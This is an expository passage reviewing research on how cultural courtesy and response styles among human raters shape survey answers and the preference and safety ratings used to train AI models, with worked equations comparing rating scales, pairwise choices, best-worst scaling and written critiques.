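The 2016 study by Smith and colleagues comes closest to testing courtesy itself. They divided the contrast between independent and group-minded people into seven dimensions, including expressing oneself versus preserving harmony with others, making one's own decisions versus being open to influence, and being different versus being similar. Participants rated how well statements such as "You like being different from other people" described them. The researchers then tested whether each dimension predicted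 agreement with 19 unrelated statements, for example about whether people can change or whether they take part in neighbourhood activities.

They tested every dimension at two levels. For harmony, they tested whether groups that value it more on average also agree more (the cultural level), and whether people who value it more than others in their group also agree more (the individual level). If people agree because they personally want to avoid friction, both links should appear.

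Groups one standard deviation above average in harmony scored about 0.37 standard deviations higher on agreement. Within groups, people who valued harmony more were no more inclined to agree than anyone else. One explanation is that courtesy is a local norm, so where people generally avoid contradiction, even those who don't care much about harmony follow the custom. We would expect this from Gu's view of Chinese politeness as a rule that people must live up to.

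Harmony-minded groups may also agree more because they differ from others in some further way. The analysis controlled for age, gender and the habit of choosing extreme answers, but not for national wealth. Fischer and colleagues found more agreement in poorer countries, as did Johnson and colleagues. Smith and colleagues also had to test the seven dimensions one at a time, because 55 groups were too few to separate their effects. Similarity to others and openness to influence each predicted a group's agreement better than harmony did. Groups that described themselves as more self-interested and less committed to others also agreed more. This link was the strongest, but Smith and colleagues had not predicted it, and courtesy is unlikely to explain it.

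### The same people asked in another way

Participants in the 2016 study also read short descriptions of 21 people, such as someone who values creativity and likes doing things in an original way, and marked how much each person was like them. The descriptions cover opposing values, so nobody has much reason to identify with all of them, but a habit of agreeing should make someone answer "like me" too often.

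Harmony had no effect on these answers at either level. Groups that valued self-reliance, consistency and self-interest were the most inclined to say "like me". The two measures of agreement were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01 across individuals and 0.11 across groups. Thai participants were close to neutral on the agree-disagree statements but had one of the highest averages on the portraits. The Baganda of Uganda had one of the highest averages on the statements and one of the lowest on the portraits.

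Smith and colleagues had expected harmony to matter in both formats. The difference could still be compatible with courtesy, because people who disagree with a statement contradict whoever wrote it, but they contradict nobody by saying that a fictional person is unlike them. This interpretation came after the result, and the two sets of questions also differed in subject, so it would need a separate test.

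In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) varied the form of the questions. National differences in response style changed with the format and distorted comparisons between countries in inconsistent ways. A developer therefore can't look up how much Malaysians or Norwegians agree in general and subtract it from their ratings of chatbots. Scoring an answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness differs from both an agree-disagree question and a comparison with a portrait, so results from those formats don't show how national groups would use the helpfulness scale. Harzing later found that asking people to rank options removed these response styles altogether.

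In an experiment a little closer to a rater's task, Harzing, Brown and colleagues (2012) studied why people choose the middle or the ends of a scale (*Response style differences in cross-national research*). Their participants were Chinese people in China and Australia, Anglo-Australians, and two groups of German students. They first placed workplace behaviours on a scale from typically Australian to typically Chinese, then rated the performance of an employee who behaved that way from low to high. They used the ends of the scale less when rating performance. Harzing attributes this to the labels, since "Australian" and "Chinese" are opposites while "low" and "high" are degrees of one thing, although it could look like reluctance to judge a colleague. People who had studied national differences also gave more extreme answers about behaviour, probably because they were more confident. Raters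 may therefore choose a middle mark out of uncertainty as well as tact.

### Answering in English

Raters may also work in a language they didn't grow up with. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, Harzing (2004) gave students in 14 countries the same questionnaire, in English for some and in their own language for others. On questions where British students differed from those who answered in their native language, the choice of language changed the average answer in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values and 16 of 34 about the ideal job. It did so in only 5 of 21 comparisons about why students had picked their optional courses, a more neutral topic.

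Harzing had already adjusted each student's answers for personal habits in using the scale, so the remaining differences concern what the students said they valued. She hypothesized that people who answer in a second language take on some of the attitudes of the culture it comes from. If she is right, the language of the task can affect the standards of people who rate AI responses, even if they use the scale in the same way.

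Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report in *Response Styles in Survey Research* that people who answer in a second language agree less, choose the ends of the scale less often and use the middle more. Harzing also found that countries' responses were more alike when everyone answered in English, although this effect was very small in her later study. A developer that collects all its ratings in English may therefore slightly underestimate how much its raters' home cultures differ. It might also mistake a rater's caution in a second language for tact, because both lead raters to avoid the bottom of the scale.

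### Error or way of speaking

Survey researchers also disagree about whether to remove response styles from their data. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas treat them as error. They give an example from consumer research in which people who cared more about their health also appeared to be more ethnocentric. The correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles, so almost all of the apparent link came from how people filled in the form.

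Smith argued in 2004 that acquiescence is also "an expression of the differing styles of communication that characterize specific national cultures". If people in one country avoid contradiction in conversation, they may do the same when answering a questionnaire, and a researcher who removes this tendency from the data loses information about them. Fischer and colleagues likewise conclude that differences in national averages are meaningful. They found more agreement in poorer, less democratic countries with fewer civil liberties, and suggest that it may be a form of compliance. If so, the agreeable respondent is more like a rater who fears losing work than one who wants to be kind.

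Evidence from factual questions makes it harder to attribute response styles to courtesy. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) found a general style in people's answers to factual questions, ranging from extreme answers to middle or agreeing ones. It varied between countries in much the same way as a similar style that earlier research had found in answers to questions about attitudes. Answers tended to be more extreme when a third person was present during the interview, whereas courtesy would be expected to make them milder.

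Whether to remove a response style depends on what the data are for. Suppose a Malaysian rater writes "good" where a Norwegian with the same private opinion writes "fair". A developer comparing how well its model serves the two countries has to correct for the difference, or it will wrongly conclude that Malaysians are more satisfied. But if the developer wants the model to give feedback in a way that Malaysians find natural, the same correction would discard useful information. Adjusting for someone's high average can also remove real enthusiasm. Smith and colleagues recommend estimating response styles in every comparison between cultures, then deciding whether to discount them depending on the subject.

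### From national averages to a particular rater

None of these international comparisons measured face. Harzing, Johnson and colleagues, and Van Dijk and colleagues related agreement to broad national characteristics such as collectivism and wealth. Smith and colleagues measured harmony, which is closer to face, but they relied on people's descriptions of themselves and didn't observe whether anyone withheld criticism to spare someone else. The finding nearest to face comes from *Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* (2012), which reviews research on socially desirable answers and concludes that collectivists are more inclined than individualists to give answers that make them look good. The pattern appears between nations, between ethnic groups within a nation and between individuals. This tendency would make raters lenient only if they thought a harsh mark reflected badly on them, and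 those who wanted to seem discerning might become stricter.

Even a reliable national average would be a poor predictor of an individual rater's tendency to agree. Smith and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the variation in agreement lay between cultural groups and the rest within them. Their Malaysian and mainland Japanese averages differed by 0.43 points, a large gap in these data. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen Malaysian would still be less inclined to agree than a randomly chosen Japanese person about one time in four.

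Groups within a country can also differ as much as countries do. Christian participants in the Philippines averaged 3.73 and Muslim participants 4.03, a gap about as wide as the one between urban Britain and western China. These figures don't represent whole populations, because the researchers recruited largely through personal contacts, community groups and students' relatives.

Raters are also a selected group. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that acquiescence is generally lower among people with more education and higher among those with lower incomes. A graduate in Nairobi who rates answers about programming may therefore have little in common with the average Kenyan survey respondent. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas also cite evidence that a person's response style stays fairly stable over a year, and that acquiescence does so over four years. A developer could therefore measure each rater's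 response style with a few pairs of questions with opposite wording, instead of guessing it from nationality.

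## How the form of the question preserves or removes politeness

Measuring every rater's response style takes extra questions. A developer can sometimes make the style irrelevant by changing the form of the question. A rater who scores every answer too kindly still knows which of two answers is better, so the extra kindness isn't recorded if the rater only chooses between them. But a rater who prefers courteous answers will choose them in a comparison too.

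### Leniency and the range of the scale

Suppose a rater gives an answer the mark

y = a + b × q + error

Here q is the quality the rater privately sees in the answer, and a is leniency, the number of points the rater adds to every mark. How much of the scale the rater uses is b. With b = 1, the marks spread as widely as the private judgements, and with b = 1/2 they spread half as widely. The error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as mood or attention.

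Groups can differ both in how high their ratings are and in how extreme they are. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), for example, Japanese raters gave higher but less extreme ratings than Argentine and Italian raters. Individual ratings can also contain large errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two public collections of ratings, one of which, PRISM, uses a scale of 1 to 100. Typical raters in these collections routinely scored very similar requests and answers at least 15 points apart.

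If one rater marks both answer A and answer B, the difference between the marks is

y_A − y_B = b × (q_A − q_B) + (error_A − error_B)

Both marks included a, so it cancels. A small b narrows the gap, which makes it easier for error to reverse the order, but b alone can't put the worse answer ahead. If rater 1 marks A and rater 2 marks B, nothing cancels:

y_A − y_B = (a_1 − a_2) + (b_1 × q_A − b_2 × q_B) + (error_A − error_B)

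On a seven-point scale, a rater might privately think A deserves a 6 and B a 3. If the rater adds a point to everything, the marks become 7 and 4, still three points apart. A more cautious rater, who never goes below 5, gives 6 and 5 (a = 4 and b = 1/3 in the equation). The order is still right, but errors are more likely to reverse it. If the difference between the errors follows the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, a blunt rater's marks of 6 and 3 put A ahead 95% of the time, compared with 73% for the cautious rater's marks.

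Suppose a blunt rater gives a third answer, C, the 4 it deserves. B is worse than C, but the cautious rater gave B a 5. A developer who pools the two raters' scores would wrongly record B as the better answer.

The ends of the scale cause a further problem that the equation leaves out. Because the scale stops at 7, a rater who adds a point to everything has to give 7 both to an answer worth 6 and to an answer worth 7. The cautious rater gives 5 to everything worth 5 or less. In both cases the marks no longer show which answer the rater thought was better, and the only way to find out is to ask directly.

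Leniency also cancels out when AI judges compare two answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that the scores AI judges and reward models gave to single answers shifted with the language, while their accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed high and fairly stable.

Many researchers have concluded that when people use rating scales in unknown ways, only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah (2018) cite Harzing's work as one source of this belief, and disprove the belief in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Suppose two answers deserve scores of 4 and 3, and two raters are randomly assigned one answer each. One rater adds two points to every score and the other adds none. If the lenient rater gets the better answer, the scores are 6 and 3. If the lenient rater gets the worse answer, it scores 5 and the better one scores 4. Always trusting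 the higher score is therefore right only half the time. But the gap is three points when the order is right and one point when it is wrong, so the size of the gap carries information that the order alone does not.

Wang and Shah's method picks the answer with the higher mark with a probability that rises with the gap between the marks. One formula they suggest sets this probability at 87.5% for a gap of three and 75% for a gap of one, which makes the method right about 56% of the time. They prove that the method always does better than random guessing, however the raters distort the scale, as long as each rater gives better answers higher marks. They caution that this condition may fail in small online tasks, where people spend little time on each question.

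### A taste for courteous answers

Some raters count courtesy as part of what makes an answer good. Let p be how courteous the answer is, and c how much a point of courtesy is worth to the rater in points of quality. The mark becomes

y = a + b × (q + c × p) + error

and the difference between two marks from the same rater is

y_A − y_B = b × [(q_A − q_B) + c × (p_A − p_B)] + (error_A − error_B)

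Leniency still cancels out, but a preference for courtesy cancels out only if the two answers are equally courteous. In the example of the losing business plan, answer A explains why the plan will fail and scores 6 for quality and 1 for courtesy. Answer B praises the plan and scores 3 for quality and 5 for courtesy. B wins only if the rater gives courtesy more than 3/4 as much weight as quality (c > 3/4). If A and B scored 5 and 4 for quality instead, B would win with any c above 1/4. A mild preference for courtesy therefore changes the result mainly when the answers are close in quality.

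Developers can try to set how much weight raters give politeness through their instructions. The guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) tells raters to put correctness first and to consider politeness only when two answers are otherwise tied. But a rater who admires a gracious answer may still judge it more correct than it is.

Records of real choices give mixed evidence about c. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to mark which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, then compared those marks with people's choices. Its measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. Friendlier tone scored 0.12 in MultiPref, which combines choices by experts and non-experts, and 0.09 in PRISM. It scored only 0.02 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, while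 greater length scored 0.16 there. PRISM's raters also favoured more polite and less casual language, but its conversations concern controversial subjects, where people may value politeness more. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found almost no correlation between polite wording and being chosen in Anthropic's early preference data.

Chatbot Arena's *Sentiment Control* found a stronger pattern in the site's votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to mock them. Voters may like expressive answers more than courteous ones. All these figures are correlations, and a friendlier answer may also be a better one.

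An experiment with AI judges suggests that comparison could even magnify such tastes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped about 35% of the time when it compared the answers directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. The figures for flattery alone were about the same.

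One possible reason is that when two answers are equally good, q_A − q_B in the equation is zero, so any difference in courtesy decides the choice, however small c is. On a scale of whole points, the same difference may be too small to add a point. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers matched for quality. Their four judges gave identical scores to between 85% and 93% of the pairs, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared the answers directly. People may behave differently, but a developer who switches from scores to comparisons to remove leniency could give courtesy more influence.

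### Ranking and rating in 16 countries

Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, tested whether changing the question format removes national differences in how people use rating scales. They asked 1,965 undergraduates in 16 countries to rate the importance of 18 features of an ideal job on a five-point scale. A few years later they gave 1,714 MBA students in the same countries a longer list with a seven-point scale. The MBA students also read about six management problems and ranked the best three solutions to each. The researchers analysed four of these problems, each with seven possible solutions.

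Lengthening the scale from five points to seven reduced midpoint and endpoint answers more than it reduced the surplus of positive over negative answers. Midpoint answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and endpoint answers from 28.2% to 23.2%, while the surplus fell from 57.6 to 56.9 percentage points. Part of the drop in midpoint and endpoint answers is arithmetic, since random clicking would put 20% of answers in the middle of a five-point scale and 14% in the middle of a seven-point one. But countries also differed less on the longer scale in how often people chose the midpoint or the ends.

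Ranking removes leniency by definition, because nobody can put all seven solutions first. So Harzing and colleagues tested whether the rankings grouped countries sensibly. In the rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada, and the four English-speaking Western countries formed a tight group. In the ratings, the United States was closest to Malaysia, and the English-speaking countries were scattered. Harzing and colleagues concluded that the ratings mostly reflected how people used the scale.

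The rankings and ratings covered different subjects, however, and countries may be more alike in what people want from a job than in how they handle a difficult boss. Different groups of students also completed the two scales, at different times. Ranking didn't fully remove the effect of language either. When students answered in English, a statistical measure of the differences between countries fell by 31% for rankings and 32% for the seven-point scale, though the drop was significant for only 25% of the ranked items, compared with 69% of the rated ones.

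Ranking preserves differences in the standard of judgement, as one of the management problems shows. A manager is in a meeting with clients when a superior describes the product wrongly. The possible responses include politely correcting the superior, taking the blame for the mistake, and doing nothing because "any action you take would make your superior lose face". A student who cares most about the superior's face can rank doing nothing first. Harzing and colleagues wanted to keep such differences because they were studying culture.

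### The same judgement in different formats

Suppose a blunt rater and a cautious one privately agree that A deserves a 6 and B a 3. The table shows what each might record.

| Format | Blunt rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | A 6, B 3 | A 6, B 5 |
| Forced choice | A | A |
| Forced choice with strength | A is much better | A is slightly better |
| Choice with a tie option | A | A, or a tie |
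| Thumbs up or down | A up, B down | Both up, or no vote on B |
| Safe or unsafe, if B's fault is a mild risk of harm | A safe, B unsafe | Both safe |
| Best and worst of four answers | B is worst | B is worst |
| Written critique | "B gets the tax rule wrong." | "B is clear and friendly. The tax rule may be worth checking." |

On a point scale, softened criticism and real satisfaction both produce many high marks. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate the answers of Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the marks were above the midpoint, and many were 7s. Bansal and colleagues took this as a sign that the answers were good. An AI judge also put about 80% of its marks above the midpoint, which supports their reading, but it gave a 7 less than 5% of the time. The people may have been more generous with 7s, or the AI judge may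 have been reluctant to give them.

Raters also compared the same answers in pairs. Their choices disagreed with the order of the marks in 59% of 500 comparisons, usually because one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of all the comparisons. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between raters, since a fourth rater matched the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time when comparing answers.

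The format may also change what raters look for. In one case, raters who chose between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers penalised the dense one for not following the instructions. In the equations, q is the same in every format, but this case suggests that it varies a little. Developers mostly train on comparisons anyway, and Lambert reports that they keep ratings as supporting information.

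### Forced choices and ties

A tie option lets a cautious rater avoid saying which answer is worse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left it out of *HelpSteer2-Preference* to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior". Their raters first scored two answers separately on five-point scales, then had to call one slightly better, better or much better, unless both were so bad that choosing was pointless. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Some may have been too polite to mark the worse answer down, but a five-point scale is also too coarse to record small differences.

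Forcing a choice can also record a preference where the rater has none. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two AI judges gave the two answers in a pair nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The judges still picked winners when they had to compare the answers, but they often changed their pick when asked again. Wang and colleagues dealt with weak preferences by averaging several raters' verdicts on each pair. They left out of training the 22% of pairs whose average was zero.

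Recording the strength of a preference brings the effect of politeness back. A cautious rater may write "slightly better" where a blunt one writes "much better". In the most successful training method Wang and colleagues tried, the penalty for predicting a rater's choice wrongly is multiplied by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Averaging verdicts doesn't solve this if most raters are cautious. Recording only which response each rater preferred avoids the problem, but loses the difference between a serious fault and a trivial one.

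When a form offers a tie, raters often choose it. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, people called two answers equal in 30.9% of direct comparisons, and gave them equal marks in 40.8%. Courtesy can't be the only reason for ties, because they also make up 17.0% of UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by an AI model, according to *TODO* (2024). But if a rater does choose a tie out of tact, the criticism may be missing from the training data. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training on comparisons, because the usual formula doesn't cover them, so the worse answer in such a pair isn't counted as the loser.

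A plain forced choice makes raters pick a winner even when both answers are terrible. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* includes a "both bad" option, and Wang and colleagues use a similar one, so raters can reject both answers. These options also bring back leniency, because raters must judge whether the answers are acceptable as well as which is better.

### Thumbs and safety labels

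A thumbs-up button turns the mark into a yes or no. Leaving error aside, a user presses it when y is above some threshold t, which means when

q > (t − a) / b

If the threshold for a thumbs up is 4, a blunt user approves answers they consider worth more than 4. A user who adds two points to every score approves answers they consider worth more than 2. If both consider an answer worth 3, the blunt user gives it a thumbs down and the other gives it a thumbs up. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the second user is being kind or has lower standards, because both would lower the cut-off in the same way.

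Many products also let users skip the vote. Someone who dislikes an answer but doesn't want to complain can close the window, so the developer sees votes only from people willing to give them. The developer can't tell whether a skipped vote means dislike, because satisfied users skip it too.

When labeling answers for safety, a lenient rater calls borderline ones safe, so the mistakes are mostly missed harms. A rater who considers rudeness harmful may err in either direction, by labeling a blunt but accurate answer unsafe or by overlooking dangerous advice in a polite one.

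### Best and worst of four

In *best-worst scaling*, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst on some scale. *Ruddit* (2021), which used the method to measure how offensive Reddit comments are, explains why it is efficient. If A is the best of four and D the worst, the rater has settled five of the six possible comparisons, and only the order of B and C is unknown. Because the rater has to name a worst item each time, naming one reveals little about how polite the rater is.

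*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Some raters marked how positive each term was on a nine-point scale, from −4 to 4. Others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score was the percentage of times raters picked it as most positive minus the percentage they picked it as most negative. Both methods used the same total number of judgements.

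To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split each set of judgements in half and compared the two rankings of the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the judgements. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. There were only 83 of these phrases, but people often use such wording to be polite about something mediocre. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also asked raters to rate 180 terms a second time on the rating scale. The rating changed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. They didn't repeat this check for best-worst scaling.

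The raters were all native English speakers in the United States, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method removes differences between countries. It also measured whether judgements were repeatable, not whether they were sincere. If most raters share a taste for courteous answers, both halves of the data will contain it and will correlate highly. Judging a single word is much quicker than reading four long chatbot answers, so the method may be more practical for short passages, as in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), where raters picked the most and least intense sentences of praise from sets of four.

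### Written criticism

Of these formats, only a written critique lets a rater be polite and still report the whole fault. "The tax rule may be worth checking" is gentle, but it shows a careful reader where the problem is. Politeness is more harmful when the rater omits the fault or mentions it after three compliments. It is also harmful when someone scoring the critique takes its mild wording to mean that the problem is minor.

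Raters' written reasons can help a developer find out why an answer won, for example whether raters mention its accuracy or its tone. They have been less useful for training. Wang and colleagues asked their raters to justify each preference, and trained one reward model to write a justification before naming the better answer. That model picked the right answer 88.1% of the time on a standard test, compared with 90.0% for a version trained only to name the better answer.

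## What ratings of AI output and harmful text show across groups of raters

Ratings of AI output and harmful text differ across groups of raters from many countries, but culture accounts for only a small part of the variation. A simple theory of politeness predicts that certain groups will give fewer negative labels, but some of these groups give more. None of the studies below measured face, so readers can only infer courtesy from patterns that other causes can also produce.

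### The same music in Japan, Italy and Argentina

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* provides one of the clearest measurements of how people use rating scales on AI output. In the study, 140 people in Japan, 117 in Italy and 104 in Argentina listened to short clips that a model had composed to sound sweet, sour, bitter or salty. Each person gave 36 ratings, scoring clips from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities: the four tastes, six emotions such as happiness and disgust, and heat and cold. The researchers then calculated each person's average rating and the share of ratings at either end of the scale.

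| | Japan | Italy | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.69 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 5 | 26% | 47% | 48% |

The researchers treat the average rating as an index of acquiescence, which makes the Japanese group the most acquiescent of the three. In Harzing's mail survey, however, Japanese respondents agreed least and chose the middle option most. Both results may come from a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Because the Italian and Argentine averages were close to 2, most of those groups' ratings at the ends of the scale must have been 1s, meaning that the quality was absent. Raters who avoid the ends write 2 or 3 instead, which raises their average even if they have no wish to agree.

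Courtesy is a poor explanation for the high Japanese ratings, because they were higher for unpleasant emotions as well as pleasant ones. A listener who wanted to be kind about a piece of music would be unlikely to raise its score for disgust. The Japanese listeners were also younger, averaging 27 years old compared with 34 in Italy and 42 in Argentina, so nationality may not explain the whole gap.

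To remove differences in how people used the scale, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided the results by the spread of that person's ratings. This necessarily removed the overall difference between countries, because it sets everyone's average to zero, whatever made it high or low. If Japanese listeners really heard more taste and emotion in the clips, the calculation would have removed that difference too.

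After adjustment for personal rating habits, listeners in different countries still disagreed about which qualities belonged to which clips, by about as much as before. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly described rough, dissonant clips as sour, while those in Argentina described them as bitter. Personal rating habits can't explain why one group chose "sour" and another "bitter", so the listeners differed in how they judged the music as well as in how they used the scale.

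The listeners also used a slider to show whether they preferred clips from the original model or from a version with extra training on tastes. Argentine and Italian listeners leaned slightly towards the retrained version. The median in Japan was exactly neutral. Japanese listeners may have had no overall preference, rather than being reluctant to choose, because they did lean towards the original model when the clips were meant to sound salty.

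### What five safety datasets can show

Many more people have rated text and images for harm. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched major conferences for safety datasets that recorded raters' countries as well as details such as age and gender. Only eight of the 1,062 candidates qualified. Five of those eight illustrate the main designs.

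| Dataset | What people rated | Where the raters came from | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Their own conversations with chatbots | 69 countries of birth | 1 |
| D3CODE | Social media comments in English | 21 countries | About 30 |
| DICES | Conversations with a chatbot | The United States and India | About 52 |
| CREHate | Posts that may be hateful | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States | About 26 |
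| DIVE | AI-generated images and the requests behind them | Residents of Britain and the United States | About 32 |

PRISM has the widest range of countries, but only the person who held each conversation rated it. If a Brazilian participant gives a chatbot a higher score than a German participant does, the Brazilian may be a gentler judge or may have asked easier questions. The data show what people in different places talk about with chatbots and how they say they feel about the answers, but they can't separate the effect of the raters' culture from that of the conversations' content.

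*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by having people from different regions rate the same comments. Its 4,309 participants came from eight regions, and all reported good English. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region. If scores for the same comments differ between regions, the difference has to come from the raters. But social media users wrote the comments, so these raters had no reason to be polite to a developer.

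DICES is closer to a rater's ordinary work, because people judged what a chatbot had said. With about 52 raters for each conversation, one unusual rater has little effect on the results. However, the dataset covers only two countries, and American and Indian raters may differ in pay, recruitment and fluency as well as in culture. CREHate covers five countries where English is widely used, which reduces the problem of fluency but narrows the range of cultures. DIVE has a pool of raters balanced by ethnicity, age and gender, so it is more informative about groups within Britain and the United States than about differences between countries.

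Nearly all these ratings are labels for harm rather than choices between two answers. Developers use such labels to test models and train filters that block dangerous content, and also in RLHF.

### How much culture explains

Saakyan and colleagues fitted the same type of statistical model to all eight datasets. For scores on a scale, it can be written as

H_ij = β + c_i + u_i + v_j + e_ij

Here H_ij is the harm score that rater i gives item j, and β is a baseline that all ratings share. The term v_j is how harmful people generally consider the item, and u_i is how much higher or lower than other people the rater usually scores. The term c_i is the same for all raters from the same cultural zone, and e_ij is what the other terms leave unexplained. The zones come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which groups countries by their history, their religion and their people's answers to the World Values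 Survey.

The researchers fitted the model first without c_i and then with it. If culture matters, c_i should account for some of the differences that the first version attributed to individual raters. Adding it reduced the variance between raters by about 5% on average across the eight datasets. Much of that average comes from CulturalFrames, in which people looked for stereotypes in AI-generated images and the reduction was 18%. In the other seven datasets, the reduction averaged about 3%. The remaining differences were between people from the same zone.

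Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about as much as culture did. When the researchers accounted for these characteristics first, culture still improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. DIVE was one of the exceptions, perhaps because much of the information in a rater's country of birth is already in their ethnicity.

In the D3CODE ratings, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in scores, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*). Saakyan and colleagues estimate that raters in the zone of Africa and the Islamic world scored the comments about half a point higher than those in the Confucian zone, the largest gap between zones.

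The model can't separate courtesy from standards of judgement, because u_i and c_i each combine those standards with how people use the scale. A low value could mean that people soften their scores or that they are harder to offend.

### Who marks content as unsafe

If raters in some cultures avoid negative labels out of politeness, they should leave unmarked some harms that raters in other cultures report. Saakyan and colleagues looked for items that only one cultural group was likely to mark as unsafe. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values were more traditional or more secular, and by whether people prioritized economic and physical security ("survival") or tolerance and participation ("self-expression"). Between 11% and 14% of the items in the D3CODE, DICES, CREHate and DIVE datasets fit this description. A developer who hired no raters from the group that objected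 would probably have recorded these items as safe.

In one D3CODE comment, the writer complained that the Catholic Church was taking decades to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries marked it as offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. From these votes, if these were the only two groups, the test would give a probability of about 98% that their majorities really disagree.

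Other cases are much weaker. Suppose only two groups rated an item, and two of the three people in one group called it unsafe while none of the three in the other did. The probability is 64%, which passes the study's 50% threshold. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, the share of such items fell from roughly 10% to about 3% across the datasets, so some of the original 10% may reflect which individuals happened to rate an item. Davani and colleagues also chose half of the D3CODE comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them, which makes split verdicts more likely than in ordinary text.

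Saakyan and colleagues tested whether AI judges could fill the gap, using two small models they trained on the ratings, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano on low-effort settings. On D3CODE, none of the four predicted the groups' verdicts consistently better than a rule that always answered "unsafe". Larger models might do better, but the result is a reason to check an AI judge against people from each group before relying on it.

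In three datasets, when only one group of raters objected to an item, it was usually the traditional, survival-oriented group. This group was the lone objector on 289 of 485 such items in D3CODE, 107 of 130 in DICES and 85 of 123 in DIVE. In DICES, the group consists only of the Indian raters. Traditional values on the Inglehart-Welzel map include deference to authority, so the simple theory would predict fewer complaints from these raters, not more.

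How raters use scales may explain part of the result. For ratings on a scale, Saakyan and colleagues generally counted any score above the lowest as "unsafe". Someone who avoids the bottom of a scale, as the Japanese music listeners seem to have done, would appear to object to nearly everything. This could inflate the numbers for D3CODE and DIVE, but it can't explain the Indian raters' labels in DICES, where the analysis used a verdict of safe or unsafe.

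The pattern also changes between datasets. In CREHate, secular, survival-oriented raters were the group that most often objected alone, doing so on 92 of 174 items. In D3CODE, raters with the same classification objected alone on only 12 items and gave the lowest scores overall. The two datasets cover different countries, so a label such as "secular and survival-oriented" may group together people who rate very differently.

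The regional averages in D3CODE don't support a division between a polite East and a blunt West either. On a scale from 0 to 4, Davani and colleagues found the highest averages in Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). The lowest were in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", which includes China and some of its neighbours (both 0.80). China's own average was below 0.6, but that could reflect the particular group of people sampled, since more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

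Davani and colleagues also compared countries' ratings with Hofstede's cultural scores. Raters in more individualist countries reported more offence, as one would expect if people in close-knit societies hold back from reporting it. Reported offence had no significant link with power distance, although Brown and Levinson's theory would predict one. Both results are based on only 21 countries.

### Whose face a negative label protects

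Someone who believes face explains these ratings could reply that calling a text offensive can itself be considerate. A comment that insults Muslims attacks their face, and a rater who marks it as offensive is taking their side. High offensiveness scores in Egypt or India might then show more concern for face.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because any result fits if a low score shows courtesy towards the author and a high score shows courtesy towards the people insulted. To be testable, the theory would have to specify in advance whose face the rater wants to protect. It might then predict, for example, that groups will differ more over insults than over instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous but needn't embarrass anyone.

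D3CODE, by Davani and colleagues, offers a partial test because it measured how much the regions' majority verdicts varied for different types of comment. They varied most for comments that mentioned a gender, sexual orientation or religion (standard deviation 0.47), followed by comments chosen mainly because earlier raters had disagreed about them (0.41) and comments that expressed a moral sentiment (0.31). This pattern is compatible with raters wanting to defend the people mentioned, but regions also disagree about religion and sexuality themselves. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changed only the target of the insult.

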